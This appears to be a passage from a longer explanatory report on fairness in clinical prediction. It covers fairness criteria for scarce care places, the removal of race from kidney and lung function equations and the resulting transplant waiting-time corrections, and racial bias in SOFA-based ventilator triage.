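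Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, favour the approach behind equal sensitivity and equalised odds, in which a patient's group should not affect the prediction once the outcome is taken into account. They base this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, that people should have equal chances whatever their background. For scarce care, this means that patients with similar needs should have similar chances of being put forward by the model.

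They reject demographic parity because, when one group is sicker, selecting the same share of each group does not give priority to the sickest patients. They put calibration second because a hospital with few places mainly needs to rank patients correctly, and a calibrated model can still rank them wrongly. But calibration also matters when places are scarce. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the cost score's calibration against health and found the fault that had caused it to rank Black patients too low.

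Wang and colleagues measure the order with a concordance index, the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls ill sooner. Their version takes one patient from group a and one from group b:

xCI(a, b) = P(R₁ > R₂ given T₁ < T₂),

where patient 1 is from group a, patient 2 is from group b, R is the predicted risk and T is the time until the illness. Comparing xCI(a, b) with xCI(b, a) shows whether the model is better at putting one group first when it should. This fills the gap in Zong and colleagues' proposal, which looked only at how well a model ranks patients within each group.

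In data from three long-running US heart studies, a standard model of stroke risk ranked two Black patients in the right order 72% of the time and two White patients 75% of the time. For mixed pairs, it was right 83% of the time when the Black patient had the earlier stroke and 62% when the White patient did. The researchers also tested the PREVENT equations on about 20,000 patients. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the equations correctly ordered 82.5% of pairs of women and 74.5% of pairs of men. In mixed pairs, however, they were right 81.5% of the time when the man fell ill first and 75.5% when the woman did. If a hospital rationed preventive care by these scores, a higher-risk woman would be more likely to be wrongly ranked below a lower-risk man than a higher-risk man below a lower-risk woman.

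Such a gap can appear even when the model is accurate. If one group tends to fall ill earlier, accurate risk estimates will more often rank its members ahead of people in the other group, including when the person ranked lower is the one who falls ill. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simple model, that raising a group's predicted risk improves the order in one direction and worsens it in the other. Closing the gap can therefore mean understating the sicker group's risk, which moves some of its members behind healthier people. Equal sensitivity had this effect in the earlier example with 35 places. Someone who supports equal sensitivity has to think that equal chances for patients in need justify this effect, even when it disadvantages the sicker group.

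Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, argue that the right fairness criterion depends on what patients gain from a prediction. They call a policy fair if every group can expect the same benefit, comparing patients with the same outcome where necessary. If missed cases and false alarms both do harm, this definition leads to equalised odds. If a positive prediction benefits all patients regardless of their outcome, it leads to demographic parity. They suggest equal predictive values or calibration when clinicians can follow up only a few patients and may tire of alerts.

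A care-management programme partly fits two of these descriptions. Patients want places, but they do not benefit equally. A nurse who coordinates care can do a lot for a patient who has five specialists but very little for one who has none. This difference in benefit weakens the case for demographic parity, unless the hospital has reason to think that the groups' real needs are the same and its records are wrong.

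The argument from limited capacity fits better. At the hospital in Obermeyer's study, doctors received prompts about nearly all patients with scores in the upper half. If prompts about one group more often concerned people with little need, doctors might start ignoring prompts about that group. Equal predictive value guards against this, but it does not limit how many ill people in a group go without a place. A group could get very few places, all going to people who need them, while many of its other ill members get none.

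These conditions are partly moral judgements about what counts as a benefit and who should be compared with whom. Baumann (2025) argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that every technical fairness criterion involves such judgements, and finds cases in which a constraint meant to increase fairness left some subgroups much worse off.

### Counting the health a group starts with

The criteria so far judge what the model does to each group, but groups may be unequally healthy before anyone uses a model. Ordinary net benefit, which weighs cases found against needless interventions, has the same limitation. If a hospital treats nobody, the net benefit is zero for every group, although this does most harm to the group with the most illness. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*,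 therefore add the group's starting point:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit.

Here π is the share of the group that would have the outcome without treatment, and λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces that risk. A group with no illness scores 1, and a group in which everyone would fall ill without treatment scores 0.

They tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database, for a programme that helps people at risk of diabetes change their diet and exercise. Without the programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White people, 9,572 for Black people and 9,380 for Asian people. Offering it to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, using a model that included ethnicity, raised the scores to 9,808, 9,597 and 9,435. The gap between White and Asian people fell from 421 to 373, even though all three scores rose. Leaving ethnicity out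 of the model would have reduced the gain for Asian people from 55 points to 23.

As long as everyone above the threshold can have a place, the policy that is best for each group is also best overall. This no longer holds when places are capped. The team examined the effect of a cap using lung cancer scans, for which their models flagged about 4.8% of people. They supposed that only 3% or 1% could have a scan, and tried combinations of two thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth of people and one for everyone else. They discarded any combination that another beat both overall and for the most deprived fifth.

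With a 3% cap, switching from the policy that was best overall to the one that was best for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's score by 4.2 points per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8. With a 1% cap, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall differences very small, but the overall score includes the most deprived fifth's gain, which offsets part of everyone else's loss. If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else lost about 2 points on average under the 3% cap, and their combined loss was roughly twice the most deprived fifth's gain. The switch makes sense for a hospital that gives benefits to the most deprived about double weight, which many prioritarians would accept.

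Giving absolute priority to the worst-off group would be harder to defend. In the diabetes example, the programme could close only a small part of the gap between White and Asian people. So if places were scarce, every place would go to Asian people until none of them could benefit further, ahead of White people at much higher individual risk.

### How the number of places changes the cost

*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the number of places is fixed, max-min fairness applied to missed cases leads to equal sensitivity. Suppose a hospital wants to minimise the share of ill patients missed in the worst-served group. If another group has a lower share, the hospital can move places from that group to the worst-served one until the shares are equal. In detection, max-min fairness and equal sensitivity can differ. When places are scarce,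 Goethals and colleagues regard leaving some of them unused as the real levelling down.

They then measured how much fair allocation lowers precision (another name for positive predictive value) at every level of capacity, from places for 1% of people to places for everyone. They used six public datasets, including the COMPAS data on re-offending and photographs of skin conditions, and compared each fair allocation with one that took the highest scores. Averaged over all capacities, equal opportunity lowered precision by between zero and 1.4 percentage points, and demographic parity by between 0.1 and 6.9. Equal opportunity usually lowers precision less because it reallocates fewer places.

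The averages hide large differences. In four of the datasets the loss was greatest when places were few, in one it was greatest at medium capacity, and in one when there were many places. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a rule that caused little loss in a large programme will do the same in a small one. When places far outnumber the people in need, a good model has already selected most of those people, whichever group they belong to, so moving the remaining places between groups makes little difference.

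Goethals and colleagues also show that if a share r of people get places and a share b have the outcome, equal treatment can lower overall sensitivity by at most r/b. They infer that the loss is small when r is much smaller than b, but the highest sensitivity the programme can reach is then small too. If 3% of patients get a place and 20% have the outcome, the programme can reach at most 15% sensitivity, and the limit allows it to lose all 15 percentage points. Precision is therefore the more useful measure for a small programme, but they give no informative limit on precision when places are few.

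The loss from requiring fairness was also greater when the outcome's frequency differed more between groups and when the disadvantaged group was larger. When the researchers added random errors only to the disadvantaged group's data, the loss grew faster under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. This matches Bachmat and Livni Navon's finding about the loss from fairness when a model predicts illness badly in one group. Care-management programmes are likely to face this problem because patients with poor access to doctors tend to have sparser records. Better records for those patients would make predictions more accurate and reduce the loss from requiring fairness.

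None of the six datasets came from a care-management programme. The skin photographs were the only medical data, and requiring equal opportunity barely reduced performance on them, partly because the outcome was about equally common in both groups. At the hospital Obermeyer studied, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2, so the reduction could be larger there.

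A hospital can also add places and give them to the group with too few, so that nobody loses one. Goethals and colleagues calculate the maximum number needed for demographic parity. If a programme has 300 places for 10,000 patients and the under-served group makes up 12% of them, the hospital needs at most 41 more. Equal sensitivity has no comparable guarantee. If the model ranks the group's healthy members above its ill ones, the hospital might have to admit the whole group, so it would do better to repair the model first.

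## Kidney and lung function equations: one number for diagnosis and for access

Hospitals used the cost score only to fill places on a programme, but some other numbers guide both detection and access decisions. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well a patient's kidneys work, helps doctors diagnose kidney disease and choose drug doses. In the United States it also determines when many patients start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney. American laboratories calculated it with race-aware equations for about two decades, until a national task force recommended a race-free one in 2021. An estimate that understates a patient's kidney function can lead to the wrong drug dose, but it can also lead to an earlier transplant.

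### Why the equations included race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. In a healthy young adult it is usually above 90. Doctors can measure it by injecting a harmless substance and timing how quickly the kidneys remove it, but this is slow and expensive. So laboratories estimate it from a routine blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly.

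Two people with equally good kidneys can have different creatinine levels, for instance because one has more muscle, so the equations include age and sex. The first widely used equation, which came out of the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study in 1999, also included race. Researchers had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than White participants with the same measured GFR, so an equation that ignored the difference would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, including race raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21.2% in the MDRD equation and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). Laboratories usually printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everybody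 else.

Many researchers saw the race coefficient as an advance, according to Delgado, Baweja and colleagues in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*. An earlier formula, from 1976, relied on data from 249 White men. But nobody has established what the coefficient stands for. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception without evidence. Only 12% of the patients in the original MDRD data were Black, and *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a 2023 review, reports that study staff assigned each patient's ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

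### One patient, two kinds of consequence

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60, or when protein keeps leaking into the urine. As eGFR falls further, they reduce the doses of some drugs and stop others, such as the diabetes drug metformin. Patients can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or less. Those who start dialysis before they qualify this way accrue it from the start of dialysis.

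Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets the next suitable kidney. Coots and colleagues report that the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021, and that more than half of listed patients could expect to die or leave the list before receiving one.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, give the 2009 equation and the race-free one that replaced it. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, they are:

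2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The table applies both to an imaginary Black man whose kidneys slowly fail, with the results for other men alongside.

| Equation | Age 50, creatinine 1.5 | Age 60, creatinine 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Black man | 62 | 21 |
| 2009, any other man | 53 | 18 |
| 2021, any man | 56 | 19 |

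At 50, the man has kidney disease by the new equation, but by the old one he has it only if his urine contains protein. Because of the new diagnosis, his doctor tests his urine, watches his blood pressure and checks his drug doses. If his true GFR is 56, he gets useful treatment earlier, but if it is 62, he gets a needless diagnosis and perhaps too little of a drug. Either way, the consequences affect only him. For a White man with the same blood test result, the estimate rises from 53 to 56, so he might get a slightly higher dose than before.

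When he is 60, the new equation puts his eGFR under the cut-off of 20 and the old one does not, so his waiting time starts now. The old equation would have delayed his start by four or five months if his eGFR kept falling by about four points a year, as it had since he was 50. If it fell by only one point a year, the delay would be about a year and a half. The earlier start ranks him ahead of patients who join the list in the meantime and need the same kidneys.

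In Paulus and Kent's terms, the number is non-polar when used to set this man's drug doses, because he benefits most from an accurate value, and polar when used for the transplant list, because he benefits from a low one.

### The task force and the options before it

On 2 July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, which represents patients and professionals, and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' society, announced a joint task force on race in kidney diagnosis. The fourteen members who signed its interim report included kidney specialists, a laboratory scientist, a pharmacy researcher and a public health specialist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The co-chairs, Cynthia Delgado and Neil Powe, asked both organisations to appoint patients as well. Members served without pay, shared their initial leanings at the first meeting, and agreed to keep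 their discussions confidential so that they would speak freely.

The task force met more than 40 times. It heard from 97 experts at 16 of those sessions, Karen Titus reports in a magazine for pathologists. It also took testimony from about 450 other people, including students, clinicians, patients and family members.

Delgado and colleagues describe two views on removing race from the equations. Supporters argued that it would lead to earlier diagnosis, specialist referral and transplants for Black patients, whose kidney disease progresses faster on average and who receive fewer transplants. Opponents argued that race captured real influences on creatinine, even if nobody fully understood them, and that giving Black patients the value meant for everyone else could create new disparities. Delgado and colleagues noted that nobody had conclusively traced existing disparities to the race coefficient.

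The task force started with 26 possible approaches and narrowed them to five, according to its final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (2022). It compared approaches on six attributes, listed in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists: whether laboratories had a standard test, how easily they could adopt the approach, how diverse the underlying data were, how closely the results matched measured GFR, how the approach would affect care and research, and how well it served patients.

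Much of the evidence on accuracy came from a study by Inker and colleagues, which compared estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies. The table shows the median error in each group. Four members of the task force that judged the new equation, including Inker and Powe, had also helped develop it and co-wrote the study.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
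|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation without its race coefficient | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2012 equation with creatinine, cystatin C and race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

Some hospitals had already stopped using the coefficient and were giving every patient the value meant for non-Black patients. This was easy to do, but it produced the largest error for Black patients. The 2021 equation, which was refit to everyone's data without race, roughly halved that error but introduced a new one for non-Black patients.

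The gap between the groups stayed at 7.6 points, because the new equation used no more information than the old one with its race coefficient removed. Refitting only divided the error differently between the groups, and that division depends on who was in the studies. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black people in the data from zero to 100%, each group's error changed but the gap did not. In the data for the final equation, 31.5% of participants were Black.

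Measuring cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, can narrow the gap. Its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, and the equation that uses it alone has never included race. That equation had almost no group error in either group, but it was less accurate for individual patients than one that uses both creatinine and cystatin C.

On 23 September 2021, the task force recommended the 2021 creatinine equation for immediate use. It also wanted doctors to use cystatin C more often to confirm the result (American Society of Nephrology, 2021). According to the final report, the task force chose this equation because it did not use race, drew on diverse data, was available to every laboratory at once, and was accurate enough without disproportionately affecting any one group. The race-aware equation was closer to measured GFR for both groups taken together,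 but the task force required an equation without race. Dropping the race coefficient would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function too much. The equation that used both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than the one chosen, but most laboratories did not routinely test for cystatin C.

### How accurate the 2021 equations are

For both groups, 85% to 90% of the creatinine estimates fell within 30% of measured GFR, whichever version of the equation Inker and colleagues used. Doctors consider this acceptable for many purposes, but it leaves more than one patient in ten with a larger error. At a true GFR of 20, a 30% error is six points, which is more than the typical group error in the 2021 equation. The imprecision of the test is therefore a greater risk to an individual patient than the choice of equation. Group error still matters because it shifts the estimates of all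 members in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out across a group.

The 2021 equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C had a smaller error for Black participants than the 2021 creatinine equation and about the same error for others, so the gap between the groups shrank. More than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. The combined equations, old and new, put 67% to 71% of people in the right stage of kidney disease, compared with 59% to 69% for the creatinine equations.

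These results have two weaknesses that matter for transplants. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test data had a measured GFR below 30, too few to show much about how the equations perform for Black patients near the cut-off of 20. The direction of the old, race-aware equation's error is also uncertain. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies measured GFR, its estimates were unbiased for Black participants and too low for others, although the gap between the two groups did not change.

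A later review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024), pooled 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Six of the studies compared Black participants with others. Estimates from cystatin C alone were off by an average of half a point for Black participants and a tenth of a point for others. Estimates from the creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 points too low for Black participants. The creatinine results combine race-aware and race-free equations, and healthy kidney donors and ill patients, so the pooled average of 2.1 points too low does not describe any particular equation. None of the studies recorded participants' income, education or other social conditions, which might explain part of what the race coefficient captured.

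Inker and colleagues projected that the switch would increase diagnoses of kidney disease among Black adults and reduce them among others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the new equation would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults. Williams argues that the race-aware equation was the fair one, because it led to the same treatment advice for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. This is a strong argument for calibration within groups when the decision is about detection. As with statins, though, most people whose classification changes are near the cut-off, where they have the least to gain.

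The switch left the total number of veterans with kidney disease about the same at the Veterans Health Administration. But List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, found more Black veterans in the moderate and severe stages, and more disease in regions with many Black veterans. The administration can use such figures to send specialists where patients now need them.

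*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) summarises an October 2026 panel on health systems' uneven adoption of the equation. At MultiCare, in Washington State, pharmacy leaders at first resisted because they worried about drug doses. At Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, nobody opposed it, but doctors had difficult conversations about the change with people who had just learned that they had kidney disease. Because 20% to 30% of its patients pay for their own care, Cook County also had to weigh the price of cystatin C tests, and the patients who would gain most from a more accurate test may be among those least able to afford it.

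### Giving back waiting time

The task force could change what laboratories reported, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, sets the rules for transplants. From 27 July 2022, the network barred transplant programmes from using race-aware equations. That helped new patients, but people already on the list still had start dates that the old equation had delayed.

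In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to correct those dates, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a guide from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. Starting on 5 January 2023, every kidney programme had to tell its patients about the policy, look for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free equation, and apply for earlier start dates for them, all by 3 January 2024.

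OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report* shows that by July 2023 only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they had finished correcting waiting times, but patients had already received 6,103 corrections. The typical patient gained 1.7 years of waiting time, and 506 of the patients with corrections had received a kidney. One woman's start date moved from April 2019 to 2015, according to Good Morning America.

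By June 2025, 21,119 people had received waiting-time corrections, gaining a total of 51,061 years, according to a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that HealthDay summarises in *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The median gain was still 1.7 years, but the mean was about 2.4 because a minority of patients gained much more than the rest. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the benefit appeared whether or not patients had started dialysis.

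The network's own figures also show improvements for Black patients, but they are harder to interpret. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before July 2022 with the two years after. The share of Black patients who joined the list before dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, a rise equal to about 980 transplants over two years. Among Black recipients, the share who received a kidney before dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%.

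Other things changed over the same period. The table shows the chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of joining the list, for people who joined in the year before the new rule and the year after.

| Group | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |

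Asian patients gained as much as Black patients although they received no corrections. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group, and Li warns that the policy may not have caused the fall among Black patients. Khazanchi and colleagues set out to isolate the policy's effect, so their estimate is better evidence of what the corrections did.

Corrections do not add kidneys, so when a patient moves up by 1.7 years, the patients they pass wait longer. The number of transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621 between the two periods, so White patients received about 850 more kidneys even though their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. This growth made the loss to other patients hard to see, but they would have received more of the new kidneys without the corrections. Each place one patient lost on the list went to another patient, so this is not levelling down.

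### Patients without the records

A correction requires an old blood test, and many patients do not have one on file. Obayemi and colleagues reviewed the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, which runs the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The network had identified 274 Black patients there as candidates for a correction. Their cases ended as follows:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
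| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average, with a median of 1.7 and a range from one month to 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney. Two other hospitals reported success rates of 26% and 54.3%, so Northwestern's 40% is not unusual.

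Staff at Northwestern needed a test result from before dialysis that was above 20 with the race coefficient and no more than 20 without it. Some of the 104 patients may have had such a test at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose records the hospital could not see. Others may never have had one, since members of minority groups more often learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis. People who could not see a doctor early in their illness may therefore also have missed out on the added time. The study found no significant differences in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between the people who gained time and those who did not, but with 109 people in one group and 165 in the other, it could have missed moderate differences.

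Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals employ staff to help patients request old records, and that the network require hospitals to document their efforts. The network could also estimate a start date for patients without records, for example by giving them the typical gain of 1.7 years. That would be less exact and would give some patients time they had not lost, but the present rule treats all patients without records as if they had lost none.

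### Correcting the measurement or correcting the rule

Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want a more equal distribution of kidneys, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes gets priority over a sicker White one. But they object to using the kidney function equation to achieve this, and think these trade-offs should be "confronted directly". An equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function may speed up their transplants, but doctors also use that estimate to make diagnoses and set drug doses, where the error can lead to needless treatment. A rule for allocating kidneys affects only transplants, and anyone can read and debate it.

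The network made its corrections through an open rule. It named the group that had lost waiting time, explained why, and published the conditions for getting it back, without changing any patient's drug doses. Delgado and colleagues note that Black Americans' kidney function declines earlier and faster than White Americans', so two patients with an eGFR of 20 may reach kidney failure at different times. The network could adopt another open rule that gives extra waiting time to anyone whose eGFR is falling quickly. That would help many Black patients without changing the equation or asking anyone's race.

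Defenders of the race-free equation can reply that the old one was also biased. In Inker and colleagues' test data, the old equation overestimated Black patients' GFR by about as much as the new one underestimates it. Coots and colleagues call the race-aware equations "largely accurate" for both groups, which fits the original data better than the later test. Neither side has much evidence for patients near the cut-off of 20, because the test data included so few Black people with failing kidneys.

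As with the older heart-risk calculator, some objections to the race coefficient do not depend on accuracy. It sorted everyone into two groups, ignoring mixed ancestry and the diversity among Black people, and a patient's result could depend on what a doctor or clerk assumed about their race. Coots and colleagues can answer that these objections justify finding a better test, which cystatin C provides, but do not justify accepting an error because it goes in a preferred direction.

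The corrections are more generous than the 2021 equation. At Northwestern, staff could use the old result for non-Black patients, which is the 2009 equation without its coefficient. For the imaginary patient, aged 60 with a creatinine of 3.2, the old report would have given 23 if he was Black and 20 otherwise. The 20 would qualify him for a correction, but the 2021 equation gives him 21, which is above the cut-off. The rule can still be defended as equal treatment, because a White man with the same creatinine did start to accrue waiting time at that point. Critics who care about measured GFR would say that the Black patient's kidneys were probably working slightly better.

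Most of this disagreement would shrink if the network required a cystatin C test, or a direct measurement of GFR, when a patient's eGFR approaches 20. The price would matter much less than in general screening, because far fewer people would be tested and the decision is far more important for each of them. With a more accurate number, the network could decide openly how much weight to give to past disadvantage. The requirement would not correct old start dates, since few patients have old cystatin C results on file.

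Coots and colleagues write that researchers replaced race with cystatin C and that the result is roughly calibrated. This is true of the equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C, but the task force's first recommendation was the creatinine equation. MultiCare, for example, adopted that one and lets each clinician decide whether to use cystatin C. The conflict between using the equation for diagnosis and using it for access therefore continues wherever doctors rely on creatinine alone.

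### Lung function: the same change, in different directions

Doctors test lung function with a spirometer, a device that measures how much air a person can blow out. They compare the result with the value they expect for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. For decades the expected value also depended on race.

Suppose a White man and a Black man of the same age and height each blow out 3.0 litres. If the expected value for a White man is 4.0 litres, the White man is at 75% of expected. If the expected value for a Black man is 13% lower, about 3.5 litres, the Black man is at 86%, which looks much healthier. With a race-free expected value of 3.8 litres, both men are at 79%.

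The 13% comes from a 1974 comparison of Black and White asbestos workers, as Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. The study did not account for differences in the workers' social and environmental conditions, but manufacturers built versions of its figure into spirometers around the world. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor, had already used spirometer readings about 20% lower in enslaved people to argue that Black people were suited to slavery. The mathematician Kelly Miller criticised such reasoning before the century ended, to little effect.

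The dispute over lung function equations is about what to count as normal. A spirometer measures exhaled air directly, so nobody doubts the 3.0 litres. If pollution, poor nutrition and bad housing have damaged Black people's lungs more often, comparing Black patients only with each other treats the damage as normal. Researchers can check eGFR equations against measured kidney function, but to test lung equations they have to ask which one better predicts who later becomes ill or dies.

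In 2023 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society endorsed race-free values that average across groups. The change makes Black patients' lungs look worse and White patients' lungs look better. Whether this helps a patient depends on what the result is for. The table combines estimates from Horsfall and colleagues with effects inferred from the averaging.

| Use | Black adults | White adults |
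|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing lung disease | More and earlier diagnoses, some of them perhaps wrong | Fewer diagnoses |
| Fitness for firefighting | More people disqualified | Fewer people disqualified |
| Compensation for impairment | Eligibility doubles | Eligibility falls by 25% |
| Waiting time for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |

A low result helps a worker claiming compensation or a patient waiting for a lung. Under the old values, a Black worker had to lose more lung function than a White worker to qualify for the same payment. Applicants to a fire service, however, benefit from a high result, and the race-free values exclude some Black applicants who would have passed the test before, although their lungs have not changed. Lower results under the race-free values may also raise Black people's life insurance premiums.

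Surgery for lung cancer is the most worrying case. Before removing part of a lung, a surgeon must judge whether the patient can live on what remains. In a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to race-free lung function values cut the share of Black patients they would refer for surgery from 79% to 53%. Many of the patients no longer referred could lose their best chance of a cure. The drop would be an improvement if surgeons had been operating on Black patients with too little healthy lung, but finding that out would require results from real operations.

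The fault may lie in the thresholds doctors apply to the new values. They learned with the old equations which percentages were safe for surgery, and those percentages may have to change too, as the statin thresholds did when the American guideline adopted PREVENT. Surgeons could reset their thresholds based on patients' survival, fire services could test whether applicants can do the work, and compensation schemes could set their own rules for what counts as impairment. When the thoracic society recommended the race-free values, it asked for this kind of reassessment in medical, employment and insurance decisions.

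The Veterans Health Administration required all its laboratories to adopt the new kidney equation by April 2022, but it did not impose the new lung equation everywhere at once. List and colleagues report that it first compared race-specific and race-free results across its patients to look for new disparities that the change might create. It also set up focus groups to ask veterans of different backgrounds how the change might affect them. The lung test can affect veterans' treatment, their disability benefits and the jobs open to them. Meanwhile, some of its hospitals switched on their own and kept recording the race-specific results to see who gained and who lost.

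## Ventilators, Covid-19 medicines and emergency queues: rationing by predicted risk

Blood creatinine, which the kidney equations use, is also part of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which summarises how badly an intensive care patient's organs are working. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states planned to use this score to choose who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Patients waiting for a kidney can usually stay alive on dialysis, but a patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one will probably die, and the hospital may have only hours to choose.

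### Ranking patients by organ failure

American states write plans, known as crisis standards of care, for disasters that overwhelm hospitals. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, explain that these plans replace first come, first served in intensive care with priority for the patients most likely to survive. Most plans use the SOFA score to estimate this. It assigns 0 to 4 points each for blood oxygen, blood pressure, creatinine, bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), platelets (which help blood to clot) and consciousness, for a total of 0 to 24, with lower totals meaning a better chance of survival. Staff then sort patients into tiers. In a mild shortage only the bottom tier goes without ventilators, but more tiers do as the shortage worsens, until only the top tier gets them.

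Miller and colleagues tested whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same chance of survival. They used records of 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for about 15% of the stays. The table lists the tiers of three influential plans and the share of stays in each tier that ended in death in hospital.

| SOFA score | Pennsylvania tier | New York tier | Maryland tier | Deaths, White patients | Deaths, Black patients |
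|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12–14 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15–24 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 68.6% | 60.6% |

At scores up to 7, which cover 83% of the stays, Black patients died less often than White patients in the same score band. Staff who treated equal scores as equal chances of survival would therefore rank many Black patients too low. Creatinine probably explains part of the error. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points, which is consistent with the difference in creatinine that the race coefficient was meant to correct. The platelet points had the opposite error, underestimating Black patients' risk relative to White patients'. The racial gap in the total score remained after the team adjusted for age,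 other illnesses and diagnosis, and the team could not establish its cause.

To estimate how many Black patients the plans would wrongly move down, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the amount needed for those who qualified to have the same odds of death as the White patients who qualified. Under the Pennsylvania tiers in a severe shortage, another 2,601 stays would then qualify, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. The share was 9.0% under the New York tiers and 6.5% under the Maryland tiers. In a mild shortage under the Pennsylvania tiers it was only 2.3%, but those 379 stays were more than half of the 669 in which a Black patient would have gone without care.

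The 15.6% probably overstates the harm. The 2,601 stays are those of Black patients who scored 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them ended in death, compared with 3.8% for White patients in the top tier. Adding these stays to the top tier equalises the two groups' average death rates only because so few Black patients with lower scores died. A hospital trying to save the most lives has to compare the last patient it admits with the first it refuses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they simulated a fairer allocation of places on a care programme. White patients who scored 6 or 7 died in 11.1% of stays, so Black patients with those scores were less than two percentage points more likely to survive. A White patient who scored 6 may have been more likely to survive than a Black patient who scored 7.

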